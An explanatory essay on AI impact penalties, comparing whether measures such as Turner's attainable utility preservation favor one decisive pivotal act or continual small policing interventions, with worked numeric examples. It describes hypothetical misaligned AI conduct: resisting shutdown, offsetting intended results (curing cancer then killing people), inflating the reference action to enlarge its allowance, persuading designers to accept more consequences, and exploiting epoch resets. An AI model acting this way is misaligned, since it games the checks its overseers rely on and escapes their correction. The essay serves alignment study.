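# Whether impact penalties favor one decisive intervention or continual small ones

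## Impact penalties and the two ways to protect the world

An impact penalty is a term in an AI's objective that lowers a plan's score more the more the plan changes the world. The AI still pursues the goal its designers gave it, but among the plans that reach the goal, it favors those that change less. AI safety researchers proposed the penalty to guard against side effects, and many of their examples are domestic, such as a robot that has to cross a room without knocking over a vase.

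The same term can apply to an AI with a much larger job. Suppose that people order a powerful AI to prevent hostile superintelligence, meaning any AI that far exceeds human abilities and works against human interests, and to change as little else as possible. The AI could make a decisive intervention, which is one large action meant to remove the need for later ones. In this case, the action would leave nobody able to build a hostile superintelligence. The pivotal acts described by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky are usually decisive interventions in practice. Or the AI could choose continual policing, which is protection through many small interventions with no fixed end. It would watch the world's computing centers and step in whenever a project turned dangerous, for example by spoiling a training run or alerting a government.

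Either one decisive intervention or continual small ones might keep the world safe. Which changes the world less depends on how the designers wrote the penalty, because "as little as possible" is undefined until they specify how to add up many small changes and compare the total with one large change.

### Why penalize change at all

Yudkowsky's usual example is an order to paint all cars pink. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, mentions the open problem of building an AI that can do this without turning everything it could ever reach into pink cars. A very capable AI might find that the surest method is a paint made of tiny self-replicating machines, which keep replicating after the last car is pink. If the designers forbade that method by name, they would still have to forbid every other ruinous shortcut, including ones they had not thought of.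 To do that in general, they would have to explain to the AI what makes an outcome bad, which nobody knows how to do. Explaining what makes a change big looks easier. Runaway machines are a big change whether or not anyone has judged them bad, so an AI that avoided big changes in general would avoid this one without a specific warning.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued for penalizing impact in more ordinary machines. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer who foresees this can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or scrape a wall. They also expected unplanned changes to do harm on average, because the present state of things may already reflect what people want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers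 to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, accordingly treat a penalty on change as a rough substitute for everything the designer didn't specify about how to behave.

People who disagree about what is good may still agree about what has a large impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, observe that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. They also point out that overrating impact is the safer error, because an AI that overrates the impact of its actions does less than it could, which makes it less useful but causes no disaster. This argument is weaker for a protective AI than for a cleaning robot, since a protective AI that overrates its impact, and so doesn't act, lets the disaster happen.

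The harder objection is that size may depend on values. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument of Stuart Armstrong's in which an AI calculates that its actions have moved the Earth very slightly, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues give a smaller case, a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller picks the reaction with the least waste by mass, even if that waste is mostly poison and another reaction would have produced a larger amount of something harmless. In both cases, the measure is useful only if it reflects something about what people care about. The remaining hope is that a rough sense of which changes matter is easier to teach than a full account of which changes are good.

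Another difficulty is that every action changes everything a little. Moving an arm stirs the air and eventually changes the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed describing the world coarsely, using millions or billions of varied quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measuring how much the AI's presence shifts the probabilities of their values. An AI could hardly take over the world without shifting some of these probabilities. Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) instead defined impact as change in how well the AI could pursue a range of goals. Turner returned to the pink cars to check this definition against intuition. Painting the cars leaves nearly every other project as feasible as before, but filling the universe with pink cars rules out almost every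 other use of it.

### The general form

Whatever the measure, most proposals combine it with the goal in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as *u* − *μR*, where *u* scores success at the task, *R* is the measured impact, and *μ* is a number that fixes how much impact matters. Turner divides by an allowance where they multiply by a weight. In a simplified notation:

score = *u* − *P* / *A*

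Here *P* is the penalty for the plan's impact and *A* is the allowance. The two forms are equivalent when *μ* = 1/*A*, but an allowance is easier to interpret. Turner sets the allowance by multiplying the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, by a number that the designers choose. They can start with a low number and raise it slowly.

In a made-up example, let *u* be the probability that the world escapes hostile superintelligence, and let the allowance be 10. If the AI does nothing, the probability is 0.6 and the penalty is zero, so the score is 0.6. A plan that raises the probability to 0.9 with an impact of 2 scores 0.9 − 2/10 = 0.7, so the AI adopts it. With an impact of 4, the same plan would score 0.5, and the AI would do nothing. The AI's impact budget, the total measured impact it may cause before doing nothing becomes its best choice, is the allowance times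 the available improvement in *u*, which here is 10 × 0.3 = 3. Because *u* runs only from 0 to 1, the budget can never exceed the allowance. Armstrong and Levinstein insist that *u* have an upper limit and the penalty have none, so that no improvement in *u* can justify unlimited impact.

The impact budget can easily be too small for the job. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine using a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI will refuse to aim the laser, since a saved Earth differs enormously from a ruined one. An AI told to stop hostile superintelligence is in much the same position, because success would vastly change what would otherwise have happened. The designers must either raise the budget or exempt the result they want from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution uses two AIs. Each calculates one of the laser's coordinates while assuming the other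 AI is switched off, so neither expects its answer to make any difference. Together, their answers aim the laser at the asteroid. The method fails if the two AIs are robots that can see each other working.

Once the designers have found some way to allow success despite the penalty, the penalty can rank the plans that succeed. Under the simple formula above, a penalty that is equal for every successful plan doesn't affect the ranking, so only the impacts that a decisive intervention and continual policing don't share matter to the comparison.

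The allowance is hard to set. The natural procedure is to start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then relax it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designers might relax the penalty a million times while the AI still does nothing, and that the next step might make it dangerous, skipping the range where it is both safe and useful.

The alternative is a hard limit, under which the AI pursues *u* as well as it can without letting *P* exceed a fixed amount. Amodei and colleagues already mentioned both options, a preference for smaller side effects and a limited "budget" of impact. Lindner and colleagues explain that the penalty weight can serve as a Lagrange multiplier, set so that the penalized problem and the constrained problem have the same solution.

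The penalty and a hard limit can still lead to different choices when the AI has only a few plans to choose from. Suppose a modest plan improves *u* by 0.4 at an impact of 5, and an ambitious plan improves it by 0.9 at an impact of 10. Under the penalty, the AI does nothing until the allowance passes about 11, and then always takes the ambitious plan, so no allowance makes it choose the modest one. A hard limit of 7 does, because it rules out the ambitious plan. But a hard limit doesn't discourage impact below it, so an AI under a limit of 7 has no reason to prefer a plan with an impact of 1 to an equally effective plan with an impact of 6.

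### Comparison with inaction

An impact penalty measures change against a reference point called the baseline. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the baseline is the world as the AI found it, the AI would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. Most proposals therefore compare what happens when the AI acts with what would have happened had it done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein, for example, use the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. But doing nothing is not always harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. An AI on permanent guard is more like that driver than like the robot with the vase, since people may come to depend on its protection. The comparison also depends heavily on when the imagined inaction begins, which is discussed in a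 later section.

### Bounded orders and open-ended mandates

The two ways to protect the world also suggest two kinds of machine. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes a genie from a sovereign. A genie carries out a high-level command, "then pauses to await the next command." A sovereign has "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad, possibly very long-range objectives. Arbital calls the genie a task-based AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning a general AI that carries out bounded orders from people and has no open-ended goals of its own.

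Arbital gives several reasons to think that a genie would be easier to build safely than a sovereign. A genie can ask its users what they meant before and during a task. It needs only as much power as the task requires. Its designers have to convey only what counts as doing that task safely, which may be far simpler than conveying all of human values. Yudkowsky thought there was a better than even chance that a sovereign is much harder to build.

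A decisive intervention suits a genie because people choose the act and the AI is done once it has performed it. An act with enormous effects can still be a bounded task in Arbital's sense, which means that a limited amount of effort completes it and further effort does not make it any more complete. Continual policing is not bounded in this sense, because there is always another data center to inspect and the AI can never finish carrying out the order "let no hostile superintelligence arise". In this respect, an AI that polices continually resembles a sovereign, even if each of its interventions is tiny.

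The resemblance is not exact, because people could also run a policing program through a genie, ordering one month's watch at a time and deciding each month whether to renew it. The mandate would stay bounded as long as someone really made that decision. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, records his view that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine and that each could more or less emulate the other. Grace observes that human oversight of this kind can be slow, and that closely supervised AIs may be less competitive than more autonomous ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who debated the point with Yudkowsky on Arbital, argued that a genie that needs a human involved in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would order and acts on the prediction.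 The pressure to reduce human oversight might turn a series of monthly policing orders into an open-ended mandate.

The general form of an impact penalty does not determine whether it favors one large intervention or many small ones. That depends on three choices the designers make. The first is how they add up impacts, in particular whether the total covers a single action, a year or the AI's whole working life. The second is how heavily they weight one large impact against many small ones with the same total. The third is what they measure each impact against, because a change that persists for a century may count once, when the AI makes it, or again at every step for as long as it lasts.

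## The proposal of a single minimal pivotal act

Between about 2015 and 2017, Yudkowsky set out a plan on Arbital for protecting the world with a genie instead of a sovereign. People would build a limited AI, designed to do as little as possible beyond its assigned task, and order it to perform one act that ends or greatly reduces the danger from hostile AI. They could then take their time over the harder problem of building an AI that deserves an open-ended mandate. According to *Task AGI*, a summary of the approach, aiming for a genie might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

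### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later." Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because people who learn that their project matters less than they had hoped may argue that it is still relevant through some long chain of effects. Curing cancer is not pivotal in this sense, and neither is making a billion dollars on the stock market, because people would go on developing ever more powerful AI as before.

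Arbital compares that development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, a black ace is one that ends in catastrophe, and the dealing stops at the first ace. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

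The most detailed example involves an AI that can design molecular machines but whose designers have kept it from modeling human minds in any detail. People order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each researcher gets about 27 years for every day in the outside world. The researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an advanced AI do what people intend, and they might fail. The act is pivotal anyway because it gives them practically unlimited time to check their work, when they would otherwise have been racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

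Another example is an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. A decisive intervention therefore need not last forever. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* agreed that a delay of some years can be pivotal, but only with a plan for using those years to achieve lasting safety. One of the borderline cases on Arbital's list, a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, is much like continual policing.

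The plan depends on finding a pivotal act that an AI could perform without doing certain other things, so that the AI is much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Arbital gives the example of a rock with a correct sum painted on it, which is perfectly safe but can't be used to save the world.

### What the act should minimize

In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the first advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next ones from destroying the world six months later. "Minimal" originally meant requiring the least dangerous thinking from the AI, not having the lowest impact, and such a plan may not be the one with the fewest risky-looking actions.

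A plan with small direct effects can still require an AI with dangerous abilities. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested using an AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Such an AI would produce only ideas, so its direct effects might be small. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than engineering microscopic machines. The same reasoning counts against some forms of continual policing. An AI that protects the world by warning governments may change very little with each warning, but it has to predict how officials will react.

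The proposal also limits how much the AI tries to do. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* shows that a deadline is not enough, using the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron until the workshop floods. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The goal covers a small space and a short time, and the score can't exceed 1. But the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always raises the probability a little, so the broom keeps pouring. The remedy is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, so that raising the probability further gains nothing.

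An order to prevent hostile superintelligence has the same flaw if the AI maximizes its chance of success. It could never be certain that it had stopped the last dangerous project, so it would keep searching, and the decisive intervention would become continual policing. If it needed only a 95% chance of success, it could stop. But Arbital notes that the broom could still flood the workshop, or destroy the world after one o'clock, because the threshold doesn't forbid unnecessary effort or impact. The impact penalty is supposed to add that restriction.

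An AI can try too hard to minimize its impact. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, observed that a low-impact AI might paint one car pink while trying as hard as possible to minimize every other effect. He wanted the AI to reduce its side effects reasonably well and then stop, a property he called mild optimization. No one had a description of mild optimization that an AI would still follow when modifying itself or building other machines.

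The last limit is on capability. Arbital's *Limited AGI* recommends that the AI not run dangerous searches at all, rather than run them and reliably return safe answers. This is difficult because more power helps with nearly every goal, so the designers would have to suppress the tendency to acquire it in many places. A general AI also has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't build one to be stronger than the other.

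### Stopping the AI and undoing its work

Switching off the AI may not stop processes it has already started. If it has released self-replicating machines to paint a car, they will keep working after the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, therefore proposed that the AI prepare for cancellation from the start. It would build the machines so that they and all their copies destroy themselves on an "abort" instruction. Starting the plan and then aborting it should leave the world almost unchanged.

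The AI must also be willing to stop. *Shutdown problem* explains that even an AI that only wants to bring someone coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't bring the coffee while switched off. One possible solution is a button that replaces the AI's goal with the goal of shutting down, but Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* warns that this goal is harder to write than it looks. An AI that wanted above all to be off might first build another machine to gather all the matter in the universe and make sure that nobody ever switched the AI on again. Making the AI indifferent between all outcomes doesn't help either, because indifference doesn't favor any particular action, and processes already running may continue. A goal of safely aborting earlier plans would be better than a goal of shutting down, but the article says it is probably harder to write and suggests solving shutdown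 first.

These features only partly suit a decisive intervention. An abort can help if people notice a mistake while the AI is still working, but undoing the act after it has succeeded would bring the danger back. Shutdown fits better, because a single act has an end, and designers can have the AI shut down at that point. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) later proposed an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that people remove once it has finished its task. For continual policing, this would work only if the work were divided into separate tasks, such as one for each month.

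### A result too large for the penalty

A pivotal act is meant to have a vast result, such as saving many galaxies from a superintelligence that would turn them into paperclips. A penalty that counts this result may make the AI refuse to act, as with the asteroid laser. It may also make the AI choose a plan that is less likely to work, since a plan that probably fails changes the expected future less. Or the AI may perform the act and then offset it by taking further action to cancel the measured effects. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. An AI that had made hostile superintelligence less likely might restore the old probability by setting up devices that create hostile AIs at random.

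The wording of the order affects which failure is more likely. If people order the AI only to upload fifty researchers, it gets full credit once they are running. It could then reduce its penalty, without losing any credit, by making sure that they never solve alignment. If people order it to prevent hostile superintelligence, offsetting would undo the task, so the AI is more likely to do nothing or to do the job badly.

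An allowance large enough to permit the intended result leaves almost no pressure against side effects. The made-up example in the previous section had an allowance of 10 and a plan that raised the probability of escape from 0.6 to 0.9. Suppose that the plan's side effects measure 2 and its intended result measures 1,000. The AI will do nothing until the allowance passes 3,340. With an allowance of 4,000, another 100 units of side effects, fifty times the original amount, would lower the plan's score by only 0.025, compared with 10 under the old allowance. If the measure has a maximum and the intended result reaches it, further effects add nothing to the penalty.

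### Attempts to exempt the intended result

The simplest repair, exempting everything that follows from completing the task, would exempt too much. If the AI paints the cars pink with self-replicating machines, the machines' later spread also follows from completing the task. People want to penalize that spread without penalizing the owners' noticing that their cars are pink. The most obvious difference is that people find the noticing acceptable but not the spread. To explain that difference to the AI, the designers would have to teach it which outcomes are good, which they had hoped to avoid by measuring only the size of its impact.

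Yudkowsky considered a test that doesn't refer to values, in which the AI would exempt from the penalty only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. For example, most ways of painting a car lead the owner to notice, but few lead to runaway machines. He had no rigorous method for counting the ways, and he saw that people don't always want the typical consequences. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some. The test looks even less suitable for a pivotal act, because most ways of stopping every dangerous AI project on Earth would probably do great damage.

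The designers could instead list the consequences they accept. For a cancer cure, the list might be fairly short and include people feeling healthier and a growing population. For an act that redirects the whole future, they would have to list consequences they can hardly foresee. An AI that plans across several orders would also gain by influencing the designers, for example by persuading them to accept more consequences or to give it tasks that score as lower impact.

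Turner defended the method of starting with a small allowance and raising it gradually. If the AI can't reach the goal without a large impact, he argued, then the first plan to reach it will be a clean one, with only the necessary impact. This works if the measure ranks plans as people would, the AI finds the clean plan, and a plan with more side effects doesn't score higher on the goal by being more effective. The designers would have trouble telling whether those conditions held. In the example above, the clean plan becomes acceptable at an allowance of 3,340. If the AI overlooked it, an equally effective plan with side effects of 100 instead of 2 would become acceptable at about 3,670. Designers who didn't know the size of the intended result in advance couldn't tell from the allowance which plan they had.

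Dividing the work between AIs, as Armstrong and Levinstein did with the laser, keeps the penalty from counting the intended result, but Armstrong noticed that a second AI can also keep it from counting effects that nobody wants. When two AIs share a task that either would finish alone if the other did nothing, each can conclude that its own work makes almost no difference, even though together they transform the world.

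If none of these repairs works, the measure could still serve as an alarm. The AI would list the large effects of its plan in order of size, and the operators would check them before letting it proceed. The measure would only need to make sure that the operators saw every large effect, not separate good effects from bad ones.

Christiano thought that an AI could learn most of this from human judgments. In comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, he proposed letting people reject plans with huge side effects so that the AI would learn to avoid such plans. He added elsewhere that an AI able to recognize big changes could use a change's size as evidence that people would object to it. If 1% of big changes are important, the AI can assume at least a 1% chance that people would object to any given big change.

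Yudkowsky worried about the number of false alarms. He imagined ten people who can each make four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, 440 in all. If the AI ranks a catastrophic effect 1,000th on its list of concerns, they will miss it. A pivotal act would probably produce a long list, since even its intended effects are large. But the operators could review that one plan for as long as the danger allowed, whereas with continual policing, they would keep getting new plans to review.

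### Whether a weak AI could do it

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI, and one of them would have to use that time to stop the rest from destroying the world. In 2022 he argued that no weak AI could perform such a pivotal act. He reasoned that if people could do it without a superhuman AI, they could do it already, so the act must require an AI that can do what people can't, and weakness alone would not make such an AI safe.

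As a stand-in for the act, he used the example of tiny self-replicating machines melting all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He didn't recommend it. The machines would have to operate safely all over the Earth, which made this a needlessly hard act to align, and he said he had an easier one in mind. The example was meant to indicate how much power the act would take and how politically unacceptable it would be. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch objected to AI companies carrying out such acts on their own.

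"Weak" in this argument describes the AI's abilities, not its measured impact. An impact penalty could be useful even if Yudkowsky is right, but it would have to restrain an AI capable of finding loopholes its designers had missed. The argument also assumes that safety must come from one great act. A participant in *Pivotal acts means something specific* compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection rather than one strong intervention. Another replied that AGI is too new for such comparisons to settle much, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without major deliberate action. If the first participant is right, many modest measures could together achieve what Yudkowsky thought only a powerful AI could.

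### Low impact and the work people want from AI

Christiano doubted that the main job people will need AI to do is a low-impact one. He expected them to want help with designing and enforcing agreements, negotiating, building better AI and improving institutions while the world changed faster and faster. He thought the most likely disaster was a gradual one, in which people understood less and less of what was happening and had to rely on AI to make any progress. He could not see what "low impact" would mean for an AI helping people through such changes, or why the disaster would score higher on an impact measure than the help would.

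He thought low impact made sense in a different situation, where everyone had the technology to transform the world quickly, had agreed not to use it, and worried mainly about using it by accident. He considered this situation quite unlikely. His objection applies to continual policing as well as to the pivotal act, because enforcing agreements in a changing world requires a long series of interventions, and people may not want to preserve what would happen without those interventions.

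Turner replied that a good measure could keep any single AI from pushing the world far in one direction, and that this might slow events down. He added that such a measure might let people build AIs that safely answer technical questions, which they could then use to solve other parts of alignment. But he later conceded that he had no good account of how impact measures would scale to AGI, and that "low-impact AGI can't do really ambitious stuff" seemed a fair criticism for now.

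He continued mainly because the research clarified other problems. It separates changing the state of the world from changing what people can do in it, and he expected it to help explain why AIs with very different goals tend to seek power. A penalty might also serve as a temporary precaution during training, when developers don't yet know what an AI has learned to pursue. Neither use requires the AI to perform a pivotal act.

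### From a pivotal act to an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made the pivotal act part of its strategy. It reasoned that humanity needed a stable period to make good decisions about the long-run future, and that somebody first had to end the immediate danger from AI. In 2017 it began a largely confidential research program whose eventual goal was for a minimal aligned AGI to perform such an act. MIRI later acknowledged publicly that the program had largely failed.

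Since 2023, MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it now calls for an international halt to progress toward AI smarter than humans. A halt would serve much the same purpose as the pivotal act by giving people time, but governments would have to keep enforcing it. That makes it more like continual policing by people than a decisive intervention. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only delay the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide.

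## Why adding up impact counts against continual policing

Continual policing has impacts for as long as the AI keeps doing it. If the designers' penalty simply adds up impacts, the penalty for policing grows the further ahead the AI counts. Turner's 2018 version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) sets out such a sum in detail.

### Turner's formula

*Towards a New Impact Measure* builds the penalty from single actions. Take any goal, such as getting into a certain room. The AI estimates how well it could achieve that goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it devoted itself to it. It makes this estimate twice for every action in its plan. In one case it follows the plan up to the action and then does nothing for the rest of the plan. In the other it also takes the action before it stops. The penalty for the action *a* adds up the differences over many goals:

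*p*(*a*) = sum over goals *g* of *w*(*g*) × | *Q*(*g*, with *a*) − *Q*(*g*, without *a*) |

Here *Q* is the AI's ability to achieve the goal, and *w* is the goal's weight. In the idealized version, the sum covers every goal that a computer could evaluate, and goals with shorter descriptions weigh more. The vertical bars remove the sign, so increasing the AI's ability to reach a goal incurs the same penalty as reducing it by the same amount. Turner also has the AI compare its abilities immediately after the action and use the larger of the two penalties, so an effect that fades before the plan ends still counts.

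In one of Turner's examples, a robot stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. The measure uses four goals, each with a weight of ¼: painting the next square, leaving it unpainted, being in the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket makes one goal impossible, for a penalty of ¼, while entering the closet makes two impossible, for a penalty of ½.

The score for a plan of *n* actions is then:

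score = *u* − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / (*N* × *I*)

The divisor *N* × *I* is the allowance from the general formula. The impact unit *I* is the penalty for the reference action, such as making one paperclip, and *N* is the number of units the designers allow the AI. If the robot's task is to paint the square, and *N* = 1 and *I* = 0.5, then knocking over the bucket scores 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0 and entering the closet scores −1, so the robot paints the square and stops.

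An AI could cheat by making the reference action more impactful, which would enlarge its allowance. Turner therefore adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action the AI expects to have this effect. Since *u* can't exceed 1, the penalty outweighs anything the AI could gain from succeeding at the task.

This score still covers only what the AI plans to do next. Turner noticed that an AI might press a button that is likely to complete its task, find that nothing happened, and press it again. It would never adopt a plan to press the button a hundred times, because the penalties would outweigh the gain. But it could still press the button a hundred times if each new plan included only the next press. An AI could police the world forever in the same way if each plan covered only the next month and that month's gain outweighed its penalty.

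To close this loophole, the AI carries its past penalties forward and subtracts them from the score of every plan except doing nothing from now on. The total resets to zero at the end of each epoch, which in Turner's example lasts 100 years. At every step, the AI finds the best plan for the rest of the epoch and takes that plan's first action.

### What Turner proved about the sum

No later action can reduce the total penalty, because every term is an absolute value and so can't be negative. Turner wanted this result in order to rule out offsetting after the fact. If a policing AI spoils a dangerous training run in March and helps the researchers rebuild their files in April, the repair won't reduce its total penalty and may add to it.

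The proof doesn't rule out other ways to game the measure. The AI could take early steps that lower the measured impact of a later action, or delay an impact until the epoch has ended. Turner listed both and proposed a further test that penalizes actions that don't help with the assigned task.

Turner also argued that an AI can't lower the total penalty for an action by dividing it into smaller steps. This follows from the triangle inequality, which for numbers on a line means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Suppose an action reduces the AI's ability to reach some goal from 0.8 to 0.5, a change of 0.3. If the AI takes two steps and passes through 0.6, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, which still add up to 0.3. If it passes through 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5.

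Dividing time into smaller steps can increase the penalty for the same action, however, because the total then includes rises and falls that larger steps would leave out. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner acknowledged that smaller steps could make the original penalty arbitrarily large. He reported a tentative reformulation that seemed to give the same total regardless of how the designers divided the time.

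The original formula also adds a small penalty to most actions, even harmless ones, because almost anything the AI does slightly changes the chance that people will switch it off, and an AI that is off can't achieve any goal. One commenter worried that this could stop the AI from doing anything useful. The penalty would especially discourage policing, since the AI might incur it at every intervention for decades.

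None of this proves that policing incurs a larger total penalty than a decisive intervention. The triangle inequality compares different routes to the same outcome, such as one large action and the same action split into a hundred steps. Policing and decisive intervention lead to different outcomes. After the decisive intervention, nobody can build a hostile superintelligence. After ten years of policing, people still could, but the AI has stopped everyone who came close. The policing may never have moved the world far from its expected course, so its total penalty could be much smaller.

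A decisive intervention is also rarely a single action. To disable every dangerous computing center, an AI might first gain control of them and later give that control up. AUP penalizes both the gain and the loss, even if the AI ends up with no more power than it had at the start. If the AI could do everything in one step, AUP would favor that step. The unscaled penalty for a single action can't exceed 1, however large its effects, while the penalties for a hundred small actions could total up to 100.

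### Ten years of protection

In a made-up example, the world needs protection for 120 months, until a permanent solution is ready. A decisive intervention has an impact of 40 units at the start, while policing has an impact of 0.5 units a month, or 60 units in total. Both protect the world equally well. The penalty counts the decisive intervention only once, though with some baselines it would count again for as long as its effects lasted.

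Policing adds 0.5 units of impact a month, or 60 units over 120 months. The decisive intervention adds 40, so an AI that minimizes total impact will choose it. The two totals are equal at 40/0.5 = 80 months, and policing has the lower total only over shorter periods.

If the danger never ends, any constant monthly impact will eventually add up to more than the impact of the decisive intervention. Even at 0.01 units a month, policing would reach 40 units after 4,000 months, or about 333 years, and then exceed it. This is the simplest argument that an impact penalty favors one decisive intervention. It assumes that the AI counts impacts that far ahead, that distant impacts weigh as much as immediate ones, and that eighty impacts of 0.5 are as bad as one impact of 40. A penalty that rose faster than impact would penalize the one impact of 40 more than the eighty smaller ones combined.

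### How the epoch changes the choice

An AI that plans within an epoch doesn't count the impacts of policing after the epoch ends. Suppose that its budget is 50 units, that protection for the whole epoch is worth 1, and that anything less is worth 0. The decisive intervention always scores 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. The score for policing depends on the length of the epoch:

| Length of epoch | Impact of policing | Score for policing | Score for decisive intervention | The AI's choice |
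|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 30 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Policing |
| 80 months | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Either |
| 100 months | 50 | 0.0 | 0.2 | Decisive intervention |
| 120 months | 60 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Decisive intervention |

Halving the epoch from 120 months to 60 therefore reverses the choice, even though the world and the two plans are unchanged. Over two 60-month epochs, the AI polices throughout and causes 60 units of impact, which exceeds both its budget of 50 and the impact the decisive intervention would have caused. It stays within budget in each epoch because the count restarts after the first 60 months.

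With Turner's suggested epoch of 100 years, an AI with an open-ended duty would compare 40 units of impact from a decisive intervention with 600 from policing. But its preference can change as the end of an epoch approaches. If the AI takes up its duty 60 months before a reset, policing until then causes 30 units, so it polices. If the danger persists and the next epoch lasts 120 months, policing through that epoch would cause 60 units, so the AI makes the decisive intervention. It has then caused 70 units in total, when intervening immediately would have caused 40.

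Turner recognized that as an epoch nears its end, the penalty captures less of an action's long-term impact, which might encourage the AI to wait. An infinite epoch wouldn't work either, because the long-term impact of making a paperclip would probably shrink to zero, leaving no unit for scaling the other impacts. Turner also considered having the AI always look a fixed distance ahead, but this seemed to make its later judgments conflict with its earlier ones. As a partial remedy, people could commit to shutting down an AI that resumed acting after doing nothing for a long time. That rule would be awkward for a policing AI, which ought to do nothing between threats.

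The running total can also leave a policing AI without an acceptable plan. Suppose the epoch lasts 120 months, but the AI initially expects the danger to last only 36. Policing for 36 months would add 18 units to the total, so the AI chooses it over the decisive intervention. After 36 months, it learns that the danger will last for the rest of the epoch. Further policing would bring the total to 60, and the decisive intervention would bring it to 58. Both totals exceed the budget, so the AI does nothing, even though the decisive intervention would have been within the budget at the start.

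Turner's exemption for inaction creates another problem if partial protection has some value. Let *u* be the share of a 60-month epoch during which the world is safe. At the start, the AI prefers to police for all 60 months, which scores 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. But after 25 months it can stop and score 25/60, or about 0.42, because a plan to do nothing is not penalized for what the AI has already done. It therefore stops policing with 35 months left.

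Some designs for current AI agents also keep a running total. *CASEL* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, describes an optional ledger that adds up the estimated harm of each action the agent carries out directly and blocks any that would take the total over a fixed limit. The paper proves that the expected harm of these actions stays within the limit if the estimate for each step is never lower than the true expected harm. An estimate that is only right on average doesn't meet this condition. The ledger also doesn't count harm from actions that the system handles in other ways.

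The ledger tracks harm rather than impact, but the same method could apply to a policing AI. If the limit were 50 units and policing added 0.5 units a month, an AI that didn't plan ahead would stop policing after 100 months, leaving the last 20 months unprotected. An AI using Turner's formula would foresee the total of 60 units and never begin. A fixed limit on the total counts against long-term policing whether or not the AI plans ahead, but only an AI that plans ahead can choose the decisive intervention instead.

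### Discounting later impacts

Turner's 2018 sum gives an impact in the last month the same weight as one in the first. Designers of learning systems usually discount the future, so that each step counts slightly less than the one before. Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2020), explained in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* that the impact of such a system's plan is the discounted total of its penalties.

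AUP now often appears in a form suited to these systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates it using a finite list of additional goals supplied by the designers. For each action, the AI compares the discounted reward it could obtain under each goal after that action with what it could obtain after a baseline action. One way to scale the result is to divide it by the total reward available after the baseline action, so the paperclip is no longer needed. This form penalizes each action separately and keeps no running total, so there is no lifetime budget for a long campaign of policing to use up.

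With a monthly discount factor of 0.98, the first month of policing in the made-up example still counts for 0.5 units, but the last counts for only about 0.045. The total for 120 months is:

0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹²⁰) / (1 − 0.98) ≈ 22.8

The decisive intervention happens at once, so its penalty is still 40. Policing now has the lower total penalty, and would even if it never ended, because its total could never exceed 0.5/0.02 = 25. Discounting the benefits as well would not change the choice, since both plans protect the world equally well in every month.

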